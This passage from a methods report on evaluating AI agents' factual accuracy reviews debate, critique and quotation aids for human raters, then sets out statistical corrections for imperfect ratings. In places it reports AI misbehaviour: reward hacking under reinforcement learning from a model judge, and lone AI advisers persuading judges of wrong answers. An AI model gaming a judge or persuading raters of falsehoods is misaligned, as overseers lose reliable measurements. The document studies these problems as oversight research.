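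Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy to about 85% when the checker was right, but made them clearly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. A short debate, in which raters saw one complete argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not, made no clear difference in either case. Jain and colleagues think raters may have ignored the debate.

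With more ratings per sentence, the majority verdict of raters who saw quotations was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the comparison ratings came from an earlier round and many of the same people could take part again. In a round after that, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Quotations then made no detectable difference on the hard sentences, and showing people the checker's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate. Evaluators who keep the same raters for months therefore need to test again whether the help improves accuracy.

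### Critiques

A critique can be useful even if the critic is not always right, as long as someone checks it. The experts in DeepFact improved when an agent challenged their verdicts with reasons. Glaese and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. But critics also invent flaws, and a rater who accepts every objection will reject good answers.

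In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when critiques help, using weaker language models as the judges. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In a comparison condition, the judge saw only the first model's defence of its solution.

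The researchers tried five pairings of a stronger critic model with a weaker judge. In three of them, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no clear difference. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the objections instead of just summarising them. The unsuccessful pairings met neither condition, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more than the other.

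Judges in the successful pairings accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less work.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The tasks also suit critiques unusually well. A judge can check a critic's claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through that input, but there is no comparable test for a claim that a history book is biased. Still, the first condition seems likely to hold more widely, because a critic that knows no more than the rater has little to add.

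### Debates with quotations

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Early experiments with people as debaters were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Reading these arguments did not help other people choose the right answer.

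In their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments. One question was about an alien ship's main concern in a story, and the wrong answer involved bounty hunters. The argument for that answer was that the ship said its "masters" wanted the passengers undamaged, which implied bounty hunters. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

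Judges had a few minutes to look at the story and saw short extracts that the debaters had chosen. They answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the extracts but no arguments, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The extracts had improved accuracy in the first experiment, so, as with Gemini's sentences, people benefited from the evidence but not from the argument around it.

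Debate did better when the judges could not read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly competitive debaters from New York University to argue about science-fiction stories. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

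Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates. They did so in 74% of consultancies, the comparison condition, in which a single adviser argued for one of the two answers and was assigned the wrong one half the time. The amount of quoted text can't explain this difference, since advisers quoted more per round than the two debaters combined. But advisers chose what to leave out, and in 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

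In 46% of the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the debater with the right answer did not use important evidence. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted much less than people did and often repeated quotations.

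In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from a newer version of GPT-4 by having it write 16 arguments and using the one that seemed most persuasive. On the same kind of questions, human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. Software marked each quotation in the arguments as verified or unverified, so judges could tell which ones to trust. Letting judges ask the debaters questions did not improve accuracy.

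Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive and measured how this affected the accuracy of model judges. Accuracy fell with a lone adviser, because the adviser's persuasiveness grew most when it was wrong, but rose with two debaters, because the side with the right answer gained more. If this holds generally, rewarding models for winning debates would be safer than rewarding a lone adviser for convincing a rater. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) supports this with an experiment that trained models by reinforcement learning on a model judge's feedback. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers. However, the same paper discusses earlier work in which debate training raised accuracy but made reward hacking worse.

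### Debates about real factual claims

A fictional story keeps the judge from relying on prior knowledge, but raters in a real evaluation often have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. They judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, before and after hearing from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had sources to cite. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

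The adviser was assigned the wrong side about half the time, and this explains most of its poor result. Combining Rahman and colleagues' figures gives:

| | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |
| Debate (448 sessions) | 63% | 70% |

When the adviser was wrong, it persuaded about half of the judges who had started with the right answer to give it up. But if judges had responded the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would have done as well as with the debate (0.70 × 84 + 0.30 × 37 = 70). With one that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would have been 79%.

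So debate has only been shown to beat an adviser that is wrong half the time, not a good one. Its advantage is that the result depends less on how reliable the adviser is. This matters in an evaluation because the evaluator is trying to find out how reliable the agent is.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters had no hidden text that settled the question, unlike those in the story experiments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they heard from a single adviser.

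The rise is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine of the 16 points. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for debate than the paper's title suggests.

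Combining judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues took a vote within small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Using models as judges instead of people gave mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

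### Testing help when nobody knows the answer

Every accuracy figure above required an answer key. To study how help works when raters can't check an answer, researchers therefore had to create the difficulty artificially. Michael and colleagues hid the story from raters, Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know about, and Elasky and colleagues gave weak judges problems that software could grade. None of these experiments included questions whose answers nobody could check.

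Help could work less well on such questions. In most of the debate experiments, one of two answers was right, and one debater was assigned to defend it. When an agent makes a claim at the edge of current knowledge, both sides may be wrong. Two copies of the same model may also share a misconception, and then neither will point it out. And there may be no decisive evidence to quote. Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence, since otherwise the losing side could make up a consistent story.

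The answer key can be wrong as well. Jain and colleagues' key came from other human raters, whom they describe as high quality, and even specialists miss many errors in their own fields. If the key is wrong on a share *e* of true-or-false claims, and raters' errors are unrelated to the key's, then raters who are right on a share *q* will appear to score:

measured accuracy = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*

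If the answer key is wrong on 10% of claims, help that raises raters' accuracy from 70% to 80% will seem to raise it from 66% to 74%. Errors in the key that are unrelated to the raters' errors therefore make help look less useful than it is. Help looks more useful than it is if the model helping the raters relies on the same mistaken sources as the people who wrote the key, because every mistake it passes on then counts as a correct answer.

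Some questions have no clear answer. Michael and colleagues' debaters rated about 10% of the supposedly correct answers as completely arguable. Judges could do well on these questions by guessing what the question's author had in mind, but that doesn't help when a real user asks something ambiguous.

Researchers can still look for trends in cases they can score. If help keeps working as the gap in ability between the helper and the rater grows, that is some reason to expect it to work a little beyond the point where scoring stops. The results so far are mixed. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues in which all four kinds of oversight tested, including debate, failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger. These results don't strictly conflict, since Khan and colleagues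 strengthened both debaters together.

Evaluators can also plant errors in a report, as Huang and colleagues did for DeepFact, and see whether assistance helps raters find them. This works even when the evaluators cannot check the report's other claims, but it measures only how well the assistance exposes mistakes that a person could think to insert.

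## Setting up an evaluation and estimating how many answers are true

Planted errors show how well raters find mistakes, but not how many of an agent's own claims are true. To estimate that, an evaluator can collect low-cost ratings for a large sample of claims, have experts thoroughly check some of those claims, and use the checks to correct the ratings.

### Choosing the claims and the questions

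The evaluator first decides what the final percentage should describe. It could be, for example, the share of true claims among all factual claims in the agent's October replies to users' health questions. This definition specifies the questions, the period and the unit, and excludes opinions, whereas "How truthful is this agent?" is too vague to estimate.

Next, evaluators draw questions at random from the set that the estimate covers. Some deliberately pick doubtful claims more often, as Huang and colleagues did for DeepFact. Evaluators who do this have to weight each claim by one divided by its chance of selection, or the agent will look worse than it is.

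An evaluation has to use the same unit throughout, whether that is the claim or the answer. Suppose an agent writes one report with 90 claims, 60 of them true, and ten short replies with one true claim each. Then 70% of all its claims are true, but 91% of its answers contain no false claim, and the average share of true claims per answer is 97%.

Raters then need a separate question for each property:

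| Property | Question | What the rater may consult |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Does this reply answer what the user asked? | The user's question and the reply |
| Supported | How much of the claim does this source state or clearly imply? | The claim and the cited source |
| Reliable source | Would someone who knows this subject rely on this source for a claim of this kind? | The source, its author and its date |
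| True | Is the claim true, false or still unresolved when time runs out? | Anything |

Evaluators often leave out the question about sources. Menick and colleagues hid the web address from GopherCite's raters and told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, so the ratings barely measure the quality of the sources.

### Screening raters

Menick and colleagues chose GopherCite's raters by comparing their judgements with the researchers' own. In the first round, 100 crowdworkers judged 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already judged. To join the regular team, crowdworkers had to agree with the researchers on plausibility, evidence support and preference at least 85% of the time, excluding ties. After three more rounds, the team had 113 members.

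Screening raters by their agreement with the researchers removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones who disagree for good reason. Suppose the researchers are wrong about 20% of the yes-or-no judgements in a screening test. A rater who makes no mistakes will agree with them only 80% of the time and fail, while one who shares all their misconceptions will pass. The raters who pass will then agree closely with one another, which is easy to mistake for accuracy.

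Twenty pairs are also too few to measure agreement well. If there are no ties, a rater needs at least 17 matches to reach 85%. On preferences alone, a rater who matches the researchers 75% of the time in the long run would pass about 23% of the time, and one who matches them 85% of the time would fail about 35% of the time.

Screening raters is safer with items whose answers don't depend on the researchers' opinions. Evaluators can test support ratings by altering some quotations so that they no longer support the claim, and truth ratings by including claims already known to be true or false. If many candidate raters give the same "wrong" answer to an item, someone outside the team should check whether the answer key is wrong.

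### Collecting the ratings

Known-answer claims also belong in the main task, because raters' attention can fade after they pass the screening. These claims have to look like the others, or raters will recognise them and take more care with them.

Raters should not know which system wrote an answer. A distinctive citation style can reveal the system even after its name is removed, so evaluators should put all answers in the same format and shuffle their order.

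The experts who check facts should not see the earlier ratings. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendation systems, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed a model judge's verdict, which draws labellers towards it. Experts who are drawn towards a rating repeat some of its mistakes, which makes the rating look more accurate than it is.

Evaluators also need to decide how to combine ratings before collecting them. Menick and colleagues used three screened raters per answer, or six from a wider pool, and took the majority verdict. They counted ties as failures; counting them as passes would have raised the pass rate. More votes help only if the voters make different mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated verdicts from a model judge added little when the errors were correlated.

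### Correcting a rating for its errors

Ratings can agree with the truth on most claims and still give the wrong percentage of true claims. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that with 90% agreement, the percentage of claims rated true can be up to 10 points too high or too low. If it is too high for one agent and too low for another, the agents can be ranked in the wrong order even when their actual percentages differ by almost 20 points.

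Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and explained how to adjust it. Their method also works for claims, with "supported" in place of a positive test and "true" in place of having the disease.

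Two properties of the rating matter. Its sensitivity is the share of true claims that raters mark as supported, and its specificity is the share of false claims that they mark as unsupported. Supported claims are either true claims that raters accepted correctly or false ones that they accepted by mistake:

share supported = sensitivity × share true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share true)

Solving for the share true gives Rogan and Gladen's formula:

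share true = (share supported + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a model judge that accepts 90% of true answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of false ones (its specificity). If half of an agent's answers are true, this judge accepts 60% of them (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). If 90% are true, it accepts 84%. The raw acceptance rate therefore overstates an agent's accuracy when fewer than 75% of its answers are true and understates it when more than 75% are.

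A few test errors can greatly change the corrected estimate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to HIV tests of 225 pregnant people in East Africa, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given correct negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 3.7 percentage points. If all 32 uninfected people had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%.

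The formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the sensitivity and specificity don't fit the observed rate.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect rating and 0 for one unrelated to truth. The formula divides by J, so when J is small, it greatly magnifies any error in the other figures. If the evaluator rates *n* claims and measures sensitivity on *m*₁ true claims and specificity on *m*₀ false ones, the standard error is approximately:

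standard error² = [*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *t*² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀] ÷ *J*²

Here *s* is the share supported and *t* is the corrected share true.

### A worked estimate

If experts can check claims from the same sample, a stratified estimate is more direct. The evaluator divides the claims into supported and unsupported ones, has experts check a random selection from each group, and weights each group's result by the group's size.

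Suppose raters mark 780 of 1,000 sampled claims as supported. Experts check 100 supported claims and find 88 true, then check 100 unsupported claims and find 55 true. The estimate is:

share true = 0.78 × 0.88 + 0.22 × 0.55 = 81%

The standard error combines the uncertainty about each group with the smaller uncertainty about the groups' sizes:

standard error² = 0.78² × 0.88 × 0.12/100 + 0.22² × 0.55 × 0.45/100 + 0.78 × 0.22 × (0.88 − 0.55)²/1,000 = 0.00078

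The standard error is therefore 2.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 75% to 86%.

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the same 81% if the evaluator calculates sensitivity and specificity correctly. Taking them directly from the 200 checked claims is a mistake. Raters had marked 88 of the 143 true claims as supported (62%) and 45 of the 57 false ones as unsupported (79%), and with those figures the formula estimates that 141% of claims are true. Claims marked unsupported make up half of the checked claims but only 22% of the sample, so they need less weight. With the right weights, sensitivity is 85% and specificity is 51%.

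Experts may not be able to settle every claim. Suppose that, among the claims they did not find true, 8 of the 12 supported ones and 20 of the 45 unsupported ones were unresolved rather than false. The share of claims that are true could then be anywhere from 81% to 91%, before allowing for sampling error. Evaluators should report that range instead of counting unresolved claims as false without saying so.

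### Why a weak rating saves so little work

If the experts had ignored the ratings and checked 200 claims at random, the standard error would also have been 2.8 points. The 1,000 ratings added no precision. The result would be very different if the experts had found 98 of the supported claims and 15 of the unsupported ones true:

| | Weak rating | Strong rating |
|---|---|---|
| True claims among 100 supported | 88 | 98 |
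| True claims among 100 unsupported | 55 | 15 |
| Estimated share true | 81% | 80% |
| Standard error | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Random checks needed for the same precision | about 200 | about 540 |

With the strong rating, each expert check is worth about 2.7 random checks. At DeepFact's average of about 25 minutes per claim, the 340 checks saved would have taken about 140 hours.

The difference arises because a rating helps only as far as it predicts the experts' verdicts. With the strong rating, nearly all supported claims are true and most unsupported ones are false, so verdicts vary little within each group, and the rating accounts for 73% of the variation in truth. The weak rating accounts for only 12%, because more than half of the unsupported claims are also true.

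Checking equal numbers from each group also wastes some effort, since supported claims make up 78% of the sample. The best number to check from each group is proportional to the group's size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of true claims in the group. For the weak rating, this means checking about 140 supported and 60 unsupported claims. The standard error then falls to 2.6 points, the same as with about 230 random checks.

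With the weak rating and the original split of checks, the standard error would still round to 2.8 points even with unlimited ratings. With the strong rating, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 claims would reduce the standard error from 1.7 to 1.4 points.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the agent it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert checks by more than half. Their proof also covers ratings by crowdworkers. The limit applies to the weak rating, which matches the experts' verdicts on 79% of claims, because 81% of the claims are true. The strong rating matches the verdicts on 95% of claims, so it can reduce the number of expert checks by more than half.

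### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes the cheap rating is a score instead of a yes or no, such as a model judge's probability that a claim is true. Prediction-powered inference, a newer family of methods, can use such scores. It starts from the experts' result on a random sample and adjusts it if that sample's ratings differ from the rest:

share true = share true among checked claims + λ × (average rating of unchecked claims − average rating of checked claims)

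The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the ratings get. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that for any fixed λ, the estimate stays unbiased even if the ratings are biased, because the same bias affects both averages and cancels out.

Suppose experts check 200 of the 1,000 claims, chosen at random. The sample contains 150 supported claims, of which 132 are true, and 50 unsupported claims, of which 28 are true, so 80% of the checked claims are true. In the sample, 75% of claims are supported, compared with 78.75% of the other 800. Because supported claims are true more often and the sample contains slightly too few of them, 80% is probably a little too low as an estimate for all 1,000.

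With λ = 1, the estimate rises to 84%, which is too large an adjustment for such a weak rating. The standard error would be about 3.6 points, larger than if the ratings were ignored. The best λ here is about 0.26, which gives an estimate of 81% with a standard error of about 2.7 points. For a yes-or-no rating, using the best λ gives nearly the same result as the stratified estimate when checks are allocated in proportion to the groups' sizes.

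Evaluators can also calculate in advance how many checks they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software and formulas, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the ratings are uninformative. For a standard error of 2 points, an evaluator would need about 390 random checks without ratings. With unlimited ratings and the best λ, they would need about 340 using the weak rating or 110 using the strong one.

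The Rogan-Gladen correction lacks this safeguard and can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the ratings would. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if 80% of answers are true and a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 89% for the correction to give a more precise estimate than the same number of direct human checks. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, met the corresponding condition.

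### When the experts are wrong

Each of these estimates treats the experts' verdicts as the truth. If experts make mistakes, an evaluator can apply the Rogan-Gladen formula again, with "the expert accepts the claim" as the positive test:

share true = (share accepted + share of false claims rejected − 1) ÷ (share of true claims accepted + share of false claims rejected − 1)

The experts in the worked example accepted 81% of claims. The corrected estimate depends on which mistakes they make:

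| True claims that experts accept | False claims that they reject | Corrected share true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 81% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% |
| 90.9% | 90.9% | 88% |
| 98% | 70% | 75% |
| 100% | 53% | 64% |

In the second row, the experts wrongly reject about as many claims as they wrongly accept, so the mistakes cancel out. With equal error rates of 9.1%, wrong rejections outnumber wrong acceptances because true claims are more common, so the estimate rises.

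The last row applies DeepFact's result for experts working alone, assuming they accepted all the true known-answer claims. The 81% would then fall to 64%, and the standard error would grow to about 6 points, including the uncertainty from estimating the 53% on only 120 false claims.

If experts instead had DeepFact's overall accuracy of 60.8% on both true and false claims, the formula would give an impossible 192%. Such experts would accept about 61% of true claims and 39% of false ones, so they couldn't accept 81% of all claims. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy separately for true and false known-answer claims.

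How many of each kind to include depends on the purpose. For estimating a share of true claims, Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for when errors are rare:

false claims ÷ true claims = (share rejected ÷ share accepted) × √(error rate on false claims ÷ error rate on true claims)

If experts accept 81% of claims and misjudge 20% of false claims and 5% of true ones, the ratio is about 0.5, or two true claims for each false one. DeepFact's known-answer claims were mostly false, which is useful for testing whether experts notice errors but not for measuring how often they reject true claims. Even an expert who accepted all 23 true claims could reject up to 12% of true claims in general.

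The correction also works only if experts make mistakes as often on ordinary claims as on claims with known answers. If the planted errors are unusually hard to spot, the correction will lower the estimate too far.

### Claims from the same answer

The standard errors above are correct only if each claim is true or false independently of the others. Claims in one answer, like replies from one conversation, tend to be wrong together, for instance when the agent misunderstands a study. Checking 20 claims from one report therefore reveals less about the agent than checking one claim from each of 20 reports.

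A common approximation is to divide the number of checked claims by:

1 + (claims checked per answer − 1) × correlation

The correlation is 0 if claims from the same answer are no more alike in truth than claims from different answers, and 1 if they are always all true or all false. With a correlation of 0.1, the 200 checks in the worked example give these results:

| How the evaluator chooses 200 claims | Independent checks they are worth | Standard error |
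|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 200 reports | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 4 from each of 50 reports | 154 | 3.2 points |
| 20 from each of 10 reports | 69 | 4.8 points |

It is therefore better to check a few claims from many answers, although reading more reports takes experts longer.

Evaluators can avoid guessing the correlation by using a cluster bootstrap. They draw whole answers at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until they have as many answers as before, then recalculate the estimate from all the claims in those answers. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to compare points from reviews of 82 scientific papers, redrew whole papers 10,000 times. It also redrew the model's sensitivity and specificity each time, so that the interval included the uncertainty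 in the correction.

### Why a correction may not carry over

Reusing one agent's expert checks to correct another agent's ratings saves money, but it can give a wrong estimate of the share of true claims. Suppose a second agent makes the same share of true claims (81%) but attaches its citations less accurately. Raters then mark only 75% of its true claims as supported, instead of 85%, while their specificity stays at 51%. The support rate falls from 78% to 70%. The Rogan-Gladen formula with the old sensitivity of 85% would estimate the agent's share of true claims at 59% instead of 81%.

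In practice, answers can become more accurate while fewer of the correct ones are fully supported, as happened with Google's AI Overviews between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3.

Which method fails depends on how the new agent differs from the original. Suppose a third agent makes only 60% true claims, but raters have the same sensitivity and specificity as for the original agent. Its support rate would be 70%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula would correctly give 60%. The stratified estimate would give 78% if it reused the original agent's figures of 88% and 55%, because a smaller share of the third agent's supported claims are true. Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan-Gladen method for this reason, but it works only if raters have the same sensitivity and specificity for both agents.

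*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether judges do this by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on MMLU-Pro questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology. One judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. When Fiedler used one shared correction for both models, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate than Qwen, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Separate prediction-powered corrections correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

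Mathematics lacked the clear warning signs seen in biology. The judge's J was reasonable for both models, and the difference between the two J values could have been due to chance. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points, again with an interval that excluded zero. Similar values of J are therefore not enough to justify a shared correction.

Evaluators who compare agents or subjects should check claims from each one. Replacing the judge takes less work, because the new judge can rate the claims that experts have already checked. But evaluators still have to redo the correction, since Yang and colleagues found that scores can change with the judge even when the answers stay the same.

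### Choosing a method

Some evaluators only need to know whether an agent meets a standard, such as 90% true answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a statistical test for this. The test uses a small checked sample to estimate how often a judge is wrong, then adjusts for those errors to limit false positives.

| Situation | Method | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| The rating barely predicts truth | Check a random sample and ignore the ratings | Experts are accurate |
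| The rating is yes or no, and the evaluator can choose which claims to check | Stratified estimate | Checks are random within each group |
| The rating is a score | Prediction-powered inference with a tuned λ | Checked claims are a random sample of the claims under study |
| Expert checks come from a set with a different share of true claims | Rogan-Gladen correction | Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets |
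| Two agents or subjects need comparing | A separate correction for each, with the same questions for both agents | Each has enough expert checks |
| The agent has to meet a standard | The test in *Noisy but Valid* | The judge's error rates on the checked sample carry over |
| Experts often make mistakes | A second correction based on known-answer claims | Their error rates carry over to ordinary claims |

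Whenever the sample includes several claims from the same answer, the interval also has to allow for their correlation.

### What to report

Readers should be able to recalculate the estimate from the published figures. For this, and to judge how far to trust it, they need:

- the agent's version, the dates, the source of the questions, the unit, and the treatment of opinions, refusals and claims without citations;
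- the exact wording of each rating question, and what raters could see and look up;
- how the evaluators screened raters, who wrote the screening answers, and how many candidates failed;
- the rules for ties, skipped items and unresolved claims;
- the raw support rate next to the corrected estimate, with the name of the correction method;
- how the evaluators chose claims for expert checking, and how many in each group were true, false or unresolved;
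- the rating's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, with intervals, for each agent and subject;
- the experts' accuracy on true and false known-answer claims, separately;
- a 95% interval and the sources of uncertainty that it covers (Oumi, for example, wrote that its estimates fell within "an acceptable range" but did not state the range);
- whether developers used the same kind of rating to train the agent or select its answers;
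- for a model judge, its version, settings and full instructions, and the alternatives that the evaluators tried. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, provide 45 questions for documenting this kind of evaluation, including whether the criteria changed after the evaluators saw the judge's early results.
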